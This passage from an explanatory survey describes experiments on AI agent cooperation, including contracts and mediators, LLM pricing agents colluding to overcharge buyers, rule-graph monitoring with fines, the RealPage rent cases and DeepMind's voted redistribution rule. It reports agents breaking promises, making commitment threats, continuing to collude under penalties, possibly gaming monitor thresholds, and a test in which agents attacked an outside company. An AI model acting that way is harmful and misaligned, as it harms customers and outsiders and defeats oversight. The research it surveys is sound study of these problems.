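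|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Without any mechanism, all the models nearly always defected except GPT-4o, the oldest. Contracts ranked first overall, but they were barely ahead of mediators in the prisoner's dilemma and behind both mediators and repetition in the trust game. Most of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game, where three agents have to agree instead of two. The margins of error also overlap between first and second place and between second and third, so the gap between binding agreements and reputation is much more certain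 than the order of the top three.

Reputation worked poorly partly because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Giving them more information about earlier partners made things worse.

The researchers also simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn most. Average scores under contracts, mediators and repetition then rose to at least 0.99, mainly because models that handled the mechanisms badly, such as GPT-4o, lost their users. Without a mechanism, the score fell to 0.02. The rise is probably the study's most encouraging result, because competition between selfish users usually makes a social dilemma worse.

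The average payoff can be high even when the agents' shares are unequal. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation. Claude had apparently signed contracts that were too generous, but the game was repeated only three times and Claude's result varied a lot.

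Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the main mechanisms can sustain cooperation among selfish agents, but not that it will. With contracts, it is still an equilibrium for every agent to refuse every contract and defect, because accepting achieves nothing if the others refuse. Contracts may also be too complicated for weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen had trouble with them even in the stag hunt, a simpler game that they managed under every other mechanism.

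### Contracts that agents negotiate in conversation

Real agreements cover a series of moves, and one side often has to deliver first. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested such agreements on a board of 16 squares. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue ones, and a player spends a chip of the matching colour to enter a red or blue square. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points, and each chip left over earns 5. The players can promise to spend chips on each other's moves, but nothing forces them to keep those promises. Six models each played against a copy of themselves. On average they failed to keep 32% of these promises, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller Qwen model. In some of these cases, the player didn't have the chips it needed.

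The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate language model turned the agreement into code, which moved the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the same model read the whole conversation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move.

| Boards where each player needs the other | Games in which both players finished |
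|---|---|
| Contract in code | 79% |
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

Across all the boards, contracts in code raised the joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Surprisingly, contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract at all. Their terms were not obviously worse, since both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 of the 2 squares each player needed help with, which left some trading to do. But players with an ordinary-language contract proposed less than half as many further trades. When they turned a trade down, they gave the contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with contracts in code. Wyse and colleagues think the players relied too heavily on an agreement that did not cover all the help they needed.

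On some boards, only one player could finish alone. Contracts written in code raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's, so the stronger player gained little from its position. It did much better when the contract covered sharing points instead of paying for moves. Under these point-sharing contracts, a stronger player that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer came out 7.4 points ahead in the agreement on average, and on 39% of these boards only one player received any points from the other.

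The test was small. Most models played each board once under each type of contract, and no model played with a different model. The model that drafted and interpreted the contracts was also one of the six players.

### Seeing a breach, collecting the fine and foreseeing trouble

The fine of 2.5 on the pavement assumes that every breach is noticed. If a camera catches only a share q of breaches, the expected fine is 2.5q. This must be above 2 to deter breaches, so the camera has to catch more than 80% of them. If it catches half, the fine has to be above 4. If it also wrongly accuses a robot in one in ten meetings where the robot gave way, the fine has to be above 2 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 5. A badly monitored contract therefore needs heavy fines, some of which will fall on robots that did nothing wrong.

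The quality of work is harder to monitor than a collision. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of test games for language models, includes a contract game in which an employer chooses a wage and may see only part of the worker's effort. A contract can tie payment to the effort the employer sees, but this gives the worker a reason to appear busy.

A contract between agents also needs some way to collect what they owe. In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, an agent can't break a contract, because the payment is part of its reward. In Wyse and colleagues' game, the software moves the chips, and if a player can't hand over a chip it owes under a contract written in code, it scores zero. Outside a simulation, an agent may have no money, or its owner may shut it down before it pays. A court can help only if the law holds the owner to what the agent signed. The payment must also matter to the agent. A program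 that only tries to deliver parcels on time may ignore a bill sent to its company's accounts department.

A deposit avoids some of these problems. In another task in *M3-BENCH*, both sides put down 2 points before they cooperate, and a side that breaks the agreement loses them. In the pavement game, the deposit would have to be slightly larger, because a robot gains exactly 2 points by pushing past. The deposit can still be collected if the agent disappears, but someone has to hold it and decide who broke the agreement.

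Foresight may be the hardest requirement. In its general form, the theorem requires a payment for every combination of moves in every situation, and even ten warehouse robots have far too many combinations to list. A short rule such as "whoever pushes on pays 2.5" covers them all but treats them alike, so it would fine a robot that pushed on to clear the way for a stretcher. The companies could add an exception for emergencies, but they would then need someone to check which emergencies were real. Wyse and colleagues expect contracts in code to work less well where nobody can foresee every outcome. In their test, contracts in ordinary language, which ought to be more flexible, made the players overconfident.

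### Commitments used as threats

A commitment can make a threat believable as well as a promise. In one version of the pavement game, a collision damages both robots and they each lose a point. Suppose company A announces that its robots will always push on, and that it has removed the code for giving way. Company B can then score 0 by giving way or −1 by colliding, so it gives way and A scores 5 every time. If both companies make this announcement at the same time, their robots collide whenever they meet.

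Threats can also be conditional. In the original game, A could publish a program that gives way in 40% of meetings if B's robots always give way, and never gives way otherwise. B would average 1.2 by complying and 1 by refusing, so it would comply, and A would average 4.2. B's ability to read A's code makes the threat credible rather than protecting B from it.

The contract theorem has the same weakness. The proposer gets the highest total minus what the others would get without a contract, so it gains by making their alternative worse. If A could bind itself to block B's robots until B signed, and this would leave B with −1 instead of 1, A could charge almost 4 for signing instead of 2. A would end with nearly 7 and B with just above −1. The total is still 6, so welfare measured only by adding up the scores would be the same as with an even split. Subgame perfection normally rules out such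 a threat if carrying it out would also hurt A, but a binding commitment makes the threat credible because A can no longer choose to back down.

One remedy is to enforce only agreements that both sides have accepted, not commitments that one side makes alone. This would stop A's announcement but not a harsh take-it-or-leave-it offer, for which a cap on payments would work better. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a slower method called disarmament, in which the parties take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. For example, two companies could take turns adding lines of code that rule out certain moves. The steps must be ordered so that neither side ever has a reason to stop halfway. Deciding whether such an order exists is in general NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as the search for a useful social law.

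None of this protects people outside the contract, because only the agents that sign it need to agree to it. Two delivery companies could agree to fine any robot that stops for a pedestrian and holds up the one behind it, and enforcing this efficiently would make the pavement worse for everyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms they tested could also help agents collude.

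## Pricing agents that cooperate against customers

Sellers that collude to keep prices high are cooperating, much as two delivery robots do when both give way, but their customers pay more as a result. Cooperating machines can also harm other outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test jointly attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

### What buyers lose when two firms collude

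Suppose two firms make the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the firms make qA and qB units, A's profit is

qA × (90 − qA − qB)

If A takes B's output, qB, as given, it earns most by making (90 − qB) / 2 units. Both firms do this when each makes 30, which is the Nash equilibrium. Their combined profit is highest when they make only 45 in total, or 22.5 each.

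Buyers' surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay. At a price of 40, buyers gain almost 60 on the first unit and nothing on the last. The average gain is 30 per unit, so the surplus on 60 units is 1,800.

| | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
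| Both collude | 22.5 and 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
| B cheats on A | 22.5 and 33.75 | 43.75 | 759 | 1,139 | 1,582 | 3,480 |

Collusion earns the two firms an extra 225 and costs buyers 787.5. The difference of 562.5 is lost because the firms stop making 15 units that buyers value at more than the cost of production.

The firms face a social dilemma, since each earns more by cheating if the other keeps to the agreement. The threat of retaliation can stop them from cheating if they value the next round at least 53% as much as the current one, by the same calculation as for the pavement robots. Contracts and mediators could also keep the firms to the agreement.

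### Programs that learned to punish undercutting

Sellers used to need a secret meeting, or at least a shared understanding, to keep prices up. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs could do it without either. The programs set prices in simulated markets. They started with no information about the market, could not send each other messages, and were not instructed to collude.

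The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each one keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is the prices that all the sellers charged recently. The entry estimates the profit that this choice will bring, now and later. After each round, the program changes one entry:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × best entry in the new situation)

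Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but occasionally tries one at random. If undercutting brings a good profit now but a price war later, the δ term lowers the entry for undercutting.

The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Collusion was weaker with more sellers but still substantial with three or four.

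The punishments matter because high prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to an older study in which short-sighted programs with no memory cut their output even more than far-sighted ones did. Such programs can't punish anyone, so they had probably failed to find their best strategy. A firm would soon replace software that made that mistake, but it has no reason to replace software that colludes well.

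One objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. A shop that changed its price every hour would take 34 years to get through 300,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise much earlier, but they leave the question of time open.

### Language models that fear price wars

Language models largely avoid the problem of learning time because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in a market like the one Calvano's group had used. Each firm had its own agent, which saw everyone's past prices and its own sales but did not know how demand worked. The instructions, written in everyday language, were to seek high long-term profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or the fact that the rival was also a machine.

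Pairs of agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high they went. One version, which a manager could easily write with no thought of collusion, repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit. Another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Prices were too high under both, but under the first the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would.

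The agents that charged more also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage warning against price wars, and resumed the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The written reasoning therefore influenced the agent's decision, though what a model writes is not a full account of how it decides.

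The original experiments used a model that is now old, but in the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Better reasoning therefore did not make the agents more competitive. The theory would predict this, because a patient seller in a repeated market can earn more by avoiding a price war.

### How well the results carry over to real markets

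Real competitors rarely run identical agents with identical information. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) made the sellers differ in one respect at a time. They ran most of their experiments with a small open model from DeepSeek and repeated some with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They told patient agents to value future profit and short-sighted agents to maximise profit in the current round. The figures show how far prices were above or below the competitive equilibrium.

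| Sellers | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% | −29% |

With the DeepSeek model, either difference removed more than half of the extra charge. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices too. Prices were 36% too high with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Against a Q-learning program, which didn't respond to attempts to keep prices steady, the language model never reached a stable high price. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's price.

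Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between such agents is fragile, but their results for GPT-5-mini make that less reassuring. Its mismatched pairs still overcharged customers by 36% and 42%, more than the DeepSeek model's matched pairs did, though there were only five runs of each kind.

The type of market also affects whether pricing agents collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest gets all the customers. They tested seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible pairings, for ten million rounds each, and 25 pairings ended at competitive prices. The seven did not include Q-learning, so this does not directly contradict the 2020 result, but it shows that learning by trial and error need not lead to collusion.

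Language models could keep prices high even in this market, depending on how the researchers set them up. Agents that saw their rival's full price history and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. Some mixed pairs fell into a cycle in which one agent posted a high price and the other sold just below it, and both prices could stay above cost. An auditor who read only the agent's instructions would miss these differences, so Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors also need to examine what data the agent receives and how often it acts.

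Slow learning can also hurt customers when the programs end up competing. Pairs of programs that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and ten million rounds to settle at competitive prices. Keppo's patient DeepSeek pairs took about 195 rounds, or eight days if they changed prices hourly, to settle at high prices.

There is still little evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This supports their argument for diversity and suggests that the harm also occurs outside simulations. Airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but there is little public data yet on how this affects fares.

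### Telling agents not to collude, and making them pay if they do

Owners could instruct their agents not to collude. In the *Institutional AI* experiment of January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared such an instruction with a system of monitoring and penalties. Two firms run by language models sold the same two products. Each round, they decided how much of each to make, up to 100 units in total. They could see past outputs, prices and profits and keep notes, but they couldn't send messages. The researchers looked for market division, in which each firm takes over one product and leaves the other to its rival.

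They ran the market under three regimes:

- No governance. The agents try to maximise long-run profit, with no rule about collusion.
- A written instruction. A notice in each agent's prompt prohibits coordinating output, dividing up the products, and holding back production to raise prices. It warns that somebody may be monitoring the firms, but nothing happens to a firm that ignores it.
- A public rule graph. A file lists the standings a firm can have (active, warned, fined or suspended), the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the ways back.

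Under the rule graph, an ordinary program checks the market figures each round. It looks for firms that change output in step, outputs that stay unusually close together, a product that one firm dominates, and a firm that concentrates on one product. Another program applies the penalty set in the file and records it in a log that nobody can rewrite. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce for several rounds. Two clean rounds earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level. The agents read a notice about both firms' standing before every decision.

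Like the fines on the pavement, these penalties deter a selfish firm only if the monitor catches collusion often enough. In the market at the start of this section, colluding earns each firm an extra 112.5 a round. A fine of 35% of a firm's profit would be about 354, so the monitor would have to catch at least 32% of the rounds in which the firms collude.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each regime. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing specialisation and market concentration with their levels in the Nash equilibrium. A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm was more than 2.5 times as specialised as it would be in equilibrium.

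| | No governance | Written instruction | Rule graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written instruction made hardly any difference on average, and its effect varied between models. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. The rule graph lowered the score for all six pairings. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which is further evidence against relying on diversity to prevent collusion.

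The agents still broke the rule after it had penalties attached. The system had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Much of the improvement came from a monitor that kept intervening, so the collusion might return if the monitor were switched off, which the experiment did not test.

### What the experiment leaves uncertain

Keppo and colleagues found that a written instruction can work very well. When they told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive equilibrium to 29% below it, close to the cost of production. The same model's collusion score rose when Bracale Syrnikov's group gave it their notice.

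Differences between the two markets may explain the different results. Keppo's sellers each had one product and chose its price, so an agent could comply just by charging less. In the *Institutional AI* market, each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival, so specialising may have looked like ordinary good business. The two experiments show that a written instruction to language models can succeed in one market and fail in another, and its author may not know in advance which will happen.

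An instruction also depends on the company including it in the agent's prompt. A company would have good reason to leave it out, since selling at close to cost leaves almost no profit and customers can't see the prompt. A monitor that works from market results doesn't need access to the prompt.

However, the comparison between the two rules was not quite even. The researchers tuned the fines and credits in trial runs before the experiment, whereas the written instruction was a single fixed text. The notices under the rule graph also advised firms to diversify and told them how they were doing. Runs with the notices but no fines would have shown how much of the effect came from the money.

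A more serious problem is that the score measures how the firms divide the market, not what customers pay. The experiment is modelled on a 2024 study in which firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. In that study, the price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the two firms made. If the firms specialise in opposite products, they make 85 units of each and buyers pay $57.50. In the Nash equilibrium, the firm with the lower cost ($40 a unit) makes about 47 units of a product and its rival (at $50) about 27, so buyers pay $63.33. The score would count the 80–5 split as severe collusion even though buyers pay less than in the Nash equilibrium.

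Market division can still hurt buyers later, once each firm has a product to itself and can safely cut its output. But a lower score does not prove that the rule graph saved customers money. The firms' total profits fell under it from about 79,800 to 66,800, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fines.

The monitor and the score also measure the same things, so an agent could learn to make enough of both products to stay below the thresholds while still keeping total output low. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds, and that a market of two firms leaves out contracts, new entrants and private information. They propose testing the system with three or more firms and with agents that can talk to each other.

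### When there is no agreement to prosecute

In the experiment, the researchers could fine a firm because its output looked collusive, but competition authorities usually need more than that. US federal law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law prohibits anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices. A seller that merely watches its rival's prices and decides not to undercut them generally breaks neither law, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

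This gap exists partly because it is hard to say what the seller should have done instead. A court can order two managers to stop meeting, but it can't sensibly order a petrol station to ignore the price on the sign across the road. The gap may be tolerable when people set the prices, because they find it difficult to collude without communicating, but it matters more with software that is good at it.

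The legal position depends on how the sellers came to charge the same high price:

| How the sellers coordinate | Usual legal position |
|---|---|
| Managers agree on prices and use software to apply them | An ordinary illegal cartel |
| Competitors give confidential data to one company, whose software recommends prices to all of them | Possibly illegal, if a plaintiff can prove an agreement through the software company or a harmful exchange of information |
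| Each seller's own agent learns from public prices that a price war doesn't pay | Generally no offence without further evidence of an agreement |

In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He said prosecutors expect a company's compliance programme to include somebody who understands how its pricing technology works. That could help to uncover an agreement, but it does not make high prices an offence when there is no agreement.

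Current law may even discourage companies from being open about their pricing algorithms. A law firm cited by Fish and colleagues advises companies to disclose nothing about these algorithms, because regulators could treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors. The advice makes sense, since agents that can read each other's code cooperate more easily, but it also keeps the code from customers and researchers.

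Authorities can change market conditions without waiting for proof of an agreement. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators reviewing a merger should consider whether it would give competing pricing systems the same objectives. They also recommend keeping enough sellers in a market, the proposal best supported by their data. They suggest that regulators encourage companies to use different kinds of algorithm, but this is harder to apply because mixed pairs of language models still colluded in the *Institutional AI* experiment.

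### Rents and shared software

The largest legal dispute so far concerns software that competitors share. RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords a program that recommends rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software let landlords collude to raise rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

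A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements in the renters' case. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reported the final approval on 16 October 2026. The fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who paid rent between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 on a home in a property licensed to use the software. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

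The US Department of Justice brought a separate case, which also ended in a settlement. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using confidential information from competing landlords to help set rents, but it did not have to admit wrongdoing. North Carolina was still pursuing its own case at that point, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The state alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

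Keppo's experiments give some support to restricting data, since prices fell when one seller could no longer see its rival's past prices. But those prices were not confidential, and a landlord's agent could still collect advertised rents from public websites after RealPage has stopped sharing private ones.

Two states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into adopting a price such an algorithm recommends. Plaintiffs also no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent action, which makes it easier for a lawsuit to get past the first stage. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data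 from several landlords, analyses it and recommends terms.

Both laws deal with a service that acts as an intermediary between competitors. Neither clearly applies to two sellers with separate agents that only watch each other's public prices, which was all the agents in the first language-model experiments needed to do.

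## A redistribution rule designed by AI and chosen by vote

Most shared rules help some people and hurt others in ways that are hard to compare, so somebody has to decide what counts as better for the group. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried leaving that decision to the people affected. They trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money among players and rewarded it for winning the players' votes.

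### Asimov's law about humanity

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave some of his robots a law that they must not harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm. In his 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, a robot called Giskard allows a slow process to go ahead that will make the Earth radioactive, and nobody on Earth gets a vote. Giskard thinks this will be better for humanity because it expects people to leave and settle the rest of the galaxy, but it can't be sure, and the doubt destroys it.

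The law states an aim but leaves out nearly everything a machine would need to act on it. A programmer would have to decide how to measure harm, how far ahead the robot should look, how certain it must be before it acts, and who belongs to humanity. These decisions can reverse what the law requires. Giskard should probably stop the process if only living people count, but it may have to let the process run if future settlers count equally.

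### Three measures and three winners

Even if everyone agrees on who counts, which outcome is best can depend on the welfare measure, as it did with the drones' flight plans. Suppose a rule can lead to three outcomes for two people, and higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Sum | Worst-off person's share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
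| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | **4** | 20 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** |

A has the largest sum, which is what a driver with fully prosocial weights maximises. B gives the worst-off person the largest share, and C has the largest product. The product rises when one person's share grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks. Going from B to C multiplies the first person's share by 1.4 and the second's by 0.75, so the product rises by about 5%.

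The choice of units also matters. If the second person's machine scored everything on a scale ten times as large, that person's results would be 10, 40 and 30. The sum would now pick B and the worst-off measure would pick A, although nobody's outcomes had changed. The product would still pick C, which makes it useful when machines from different makers have no common unit. A drawback is that the product is zero for any outcome that leaves one person with nothing, however well everyone else does.

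A measure that looks reasonable can also produce a rule that few people would accept. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Economist, a system that set income taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It chose rates above 50% for every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept these rates, and warn that simulated taxpayers may not behave like real ones.

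### Majorities that go round in a circle

Majorities can contradict one another, so voting may not avoid the need for a formula. Suppose three drone companies vote on whether to share their airspace by filing order (A), auction (B) or quota (C).

| Company | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy supplier that plans a day ahead | A | B | C |
| Hot-food chain with a large budget | B | C | A |
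| Small local firm | C | A | B |

Two of the three companies prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever rule they adopt, a majority would rather have a different one. If they vote on A against B first, A wins and then loses to C, but if they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the rule.

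Votes about sharing money are especially prone to this. If three people divide 12 coins by majority vote, two of them can always agree to take the third person's coins and split them, even if the proposed division is 4 coins each.

### Arrow's theorem and the ways round it

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every procedure that turns the voters' rankings into a ranking for the group, and asked for five things:

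- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- Unrestricted domain: the procedure can handle any coherent rankings the voters may have.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's choice between A and B depends only on how voters rank A against B.

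According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, no procedure meets all these conditions except in the simplest cases. The theorem applies only when there are at least three options, so it doesn't cover a vote between two.

With more options, people usually give up one of the conditions. They can relax unrestricted domain when preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite. The owners of the five robots, for example, wanted heights of 10, 11, 11, 12 and 100 metres. The middle value, 11, beats every other height in a majority vote, and the owner who wants 100 can't change the result by asking for 1,000. The drone companies' preferences form a cycle, and Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no way of lining up the options makes such preferences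 single-peaked.

Other voting methods do not satisfy independence. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the third. If three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If C, which nobody ranked first, drops out, the winner changes from B to A, by three votes to two.

Chatbot companies may use this method without calling it voting. They often ask people which of two answers is better, fit a single score to their choices, and train the model with it. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the best-fitting scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes this training as a hidden form of voting that compresses differing judgements into one reward.

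A rule can also use how much people gain or lose, rather than only their rankings. The sum, the worst-off measure and the product all do this. This approach again requires choosing a measure and finding common units.

### The investment game

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, asked people to vote on rules for dividing a shared fund, two rules at a time. Groups of four played an online game for real money. In each of ten rounds, players received coins and chose how many to put into the fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. One player, called the head, always received 10 coins a round. The other three, called the tails, all received the same amount as each other, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group.

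If everyone gets an equal share, the game is a social dilemma, because each coin in the fund returns only 0.4 to the player who put it in. The researchers started with three rules from political philosophy:

- Strict egalitarian: all four players get an equal share.
- Libertarian: each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- Liberal egalitarian: each player's share depends on the fraction of their coins that they put in, so giving 2 out of 2 counts as much as giving 10 out of 10.

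Suppose the head puts in 5 of its 10 coins, and each tail puts in both of its coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Paid to the head | Head's total after the round | Each tail's total after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The tails do best under the liberal egalitarian rule, but the head would finish with 10 coins instead of 7.5 by putting in nothing. The fund would then be worth only 9.6 coins, and each tail would get 3.2, no more than under the libertarian rule. A good rule therefore has to reward the tails while still giving the head a reason to contribute.

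The same tension appeared with real players. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with few coins quickly learned to contribute, while the head player's contributions stayed flat. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule, and under the libertarian rule the head player gradually contributed more.

### How the system learned from players

Training directly on people would have taken too long and cost too much, so the researchers built virtual players and followed four steps:

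1. They recorded people playing the game under various rules, and trained neural networks to predict how much a person would contribute next.
2. They gave the virtual players votes. In pilot games, the best predictor of people's votes was how much each rule paid them relative to the coins they received. If one rule paid a virtual player more over the whole game, and the difference was equal to one round's coins, the player voted for that rule about 80% of the time.
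3. They trained another network to divide the fund. In each of 10,000 updates, it played 512 simulated games and compared them with 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule. It then adjusted its own rule to win more of the resulting 2,048 votes.
4. They tested the rule on new people, and used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeat the process.

An extra coin therefore counted five times as much towards the vote of a player who received 2 coins a round as towards the vote of one who received 10. This weight came from a pattern in how people voted, and nobody chose it on moral grounds.

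The researchers built a family of rules that mixed the three philosophies in different proportions, then ran a tournament in which virtual voters chose between them. The liberal egalitarian rule was the strongest, so they made it the opponent. If each of the best rules had lost a majority vote to another of them, there would have been no such winner.

### What people voted for

Each group of real players tried the AI's rule for ten rounds and a rival rule for ten, in varying order, then voted on which to play again.

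| Rival rule | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| AI rule trained on purely self-interested players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The AI's rule also mostly follows the liberal egalitarian idea of rewarding people for the fraction of their coins they contribute. Its main addition is a penalty that leaves players who put in less than about half of their coins with almost nothing back. When everyone received 10 coins, 64.5% of players preferred it to the plain liberal egalitarian rule, the best existing idea. In the most unequal groups, 47.4% preferred it, which was statistically no different from a tie.

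The fourth rival shows why the researchers needed data from real people. They trained it on virtual players that only maximised their own earnings. When coins were unequal, it paid most of the fund to the tails, who had three of the four votes. The head soon stopped contributing, which left the tails worse off too, and the rival failed to win their votes even though it favoured them.

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They responded less to how much people contributed and did too little to reward tails who gave generously from the little they had.

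Each group's votes set the odds of playing the final rounds under each rule. If three of the four players chose one rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing under it and a 25% chance of playing under the other. This gave players no reason to vote against their real preference. The majorities in the table combine votes from many groups, and no group's rule was decided by simple majority.

### A shared pool that can run out

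The group's next study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), used a different game and had a different goal. A planner hands out resources from a pool of up to 200 units. Each of four players chooses how much to return, and the returned amount grows by 40%. If the planner hands out all 200 units, the players must together return about 143 to refill the pool, which leaves them about 57 to keep.

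Two simple rules failed in opposite ways. When the planner gave everyone an equal share, players kept too much, and only 5% of games reached round 40 with all four players still active. When it gave shares in proportion to what players had last returned, 60% of games lasted to round 40, but none with all four players still active. A player who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, and so could never return anything again.

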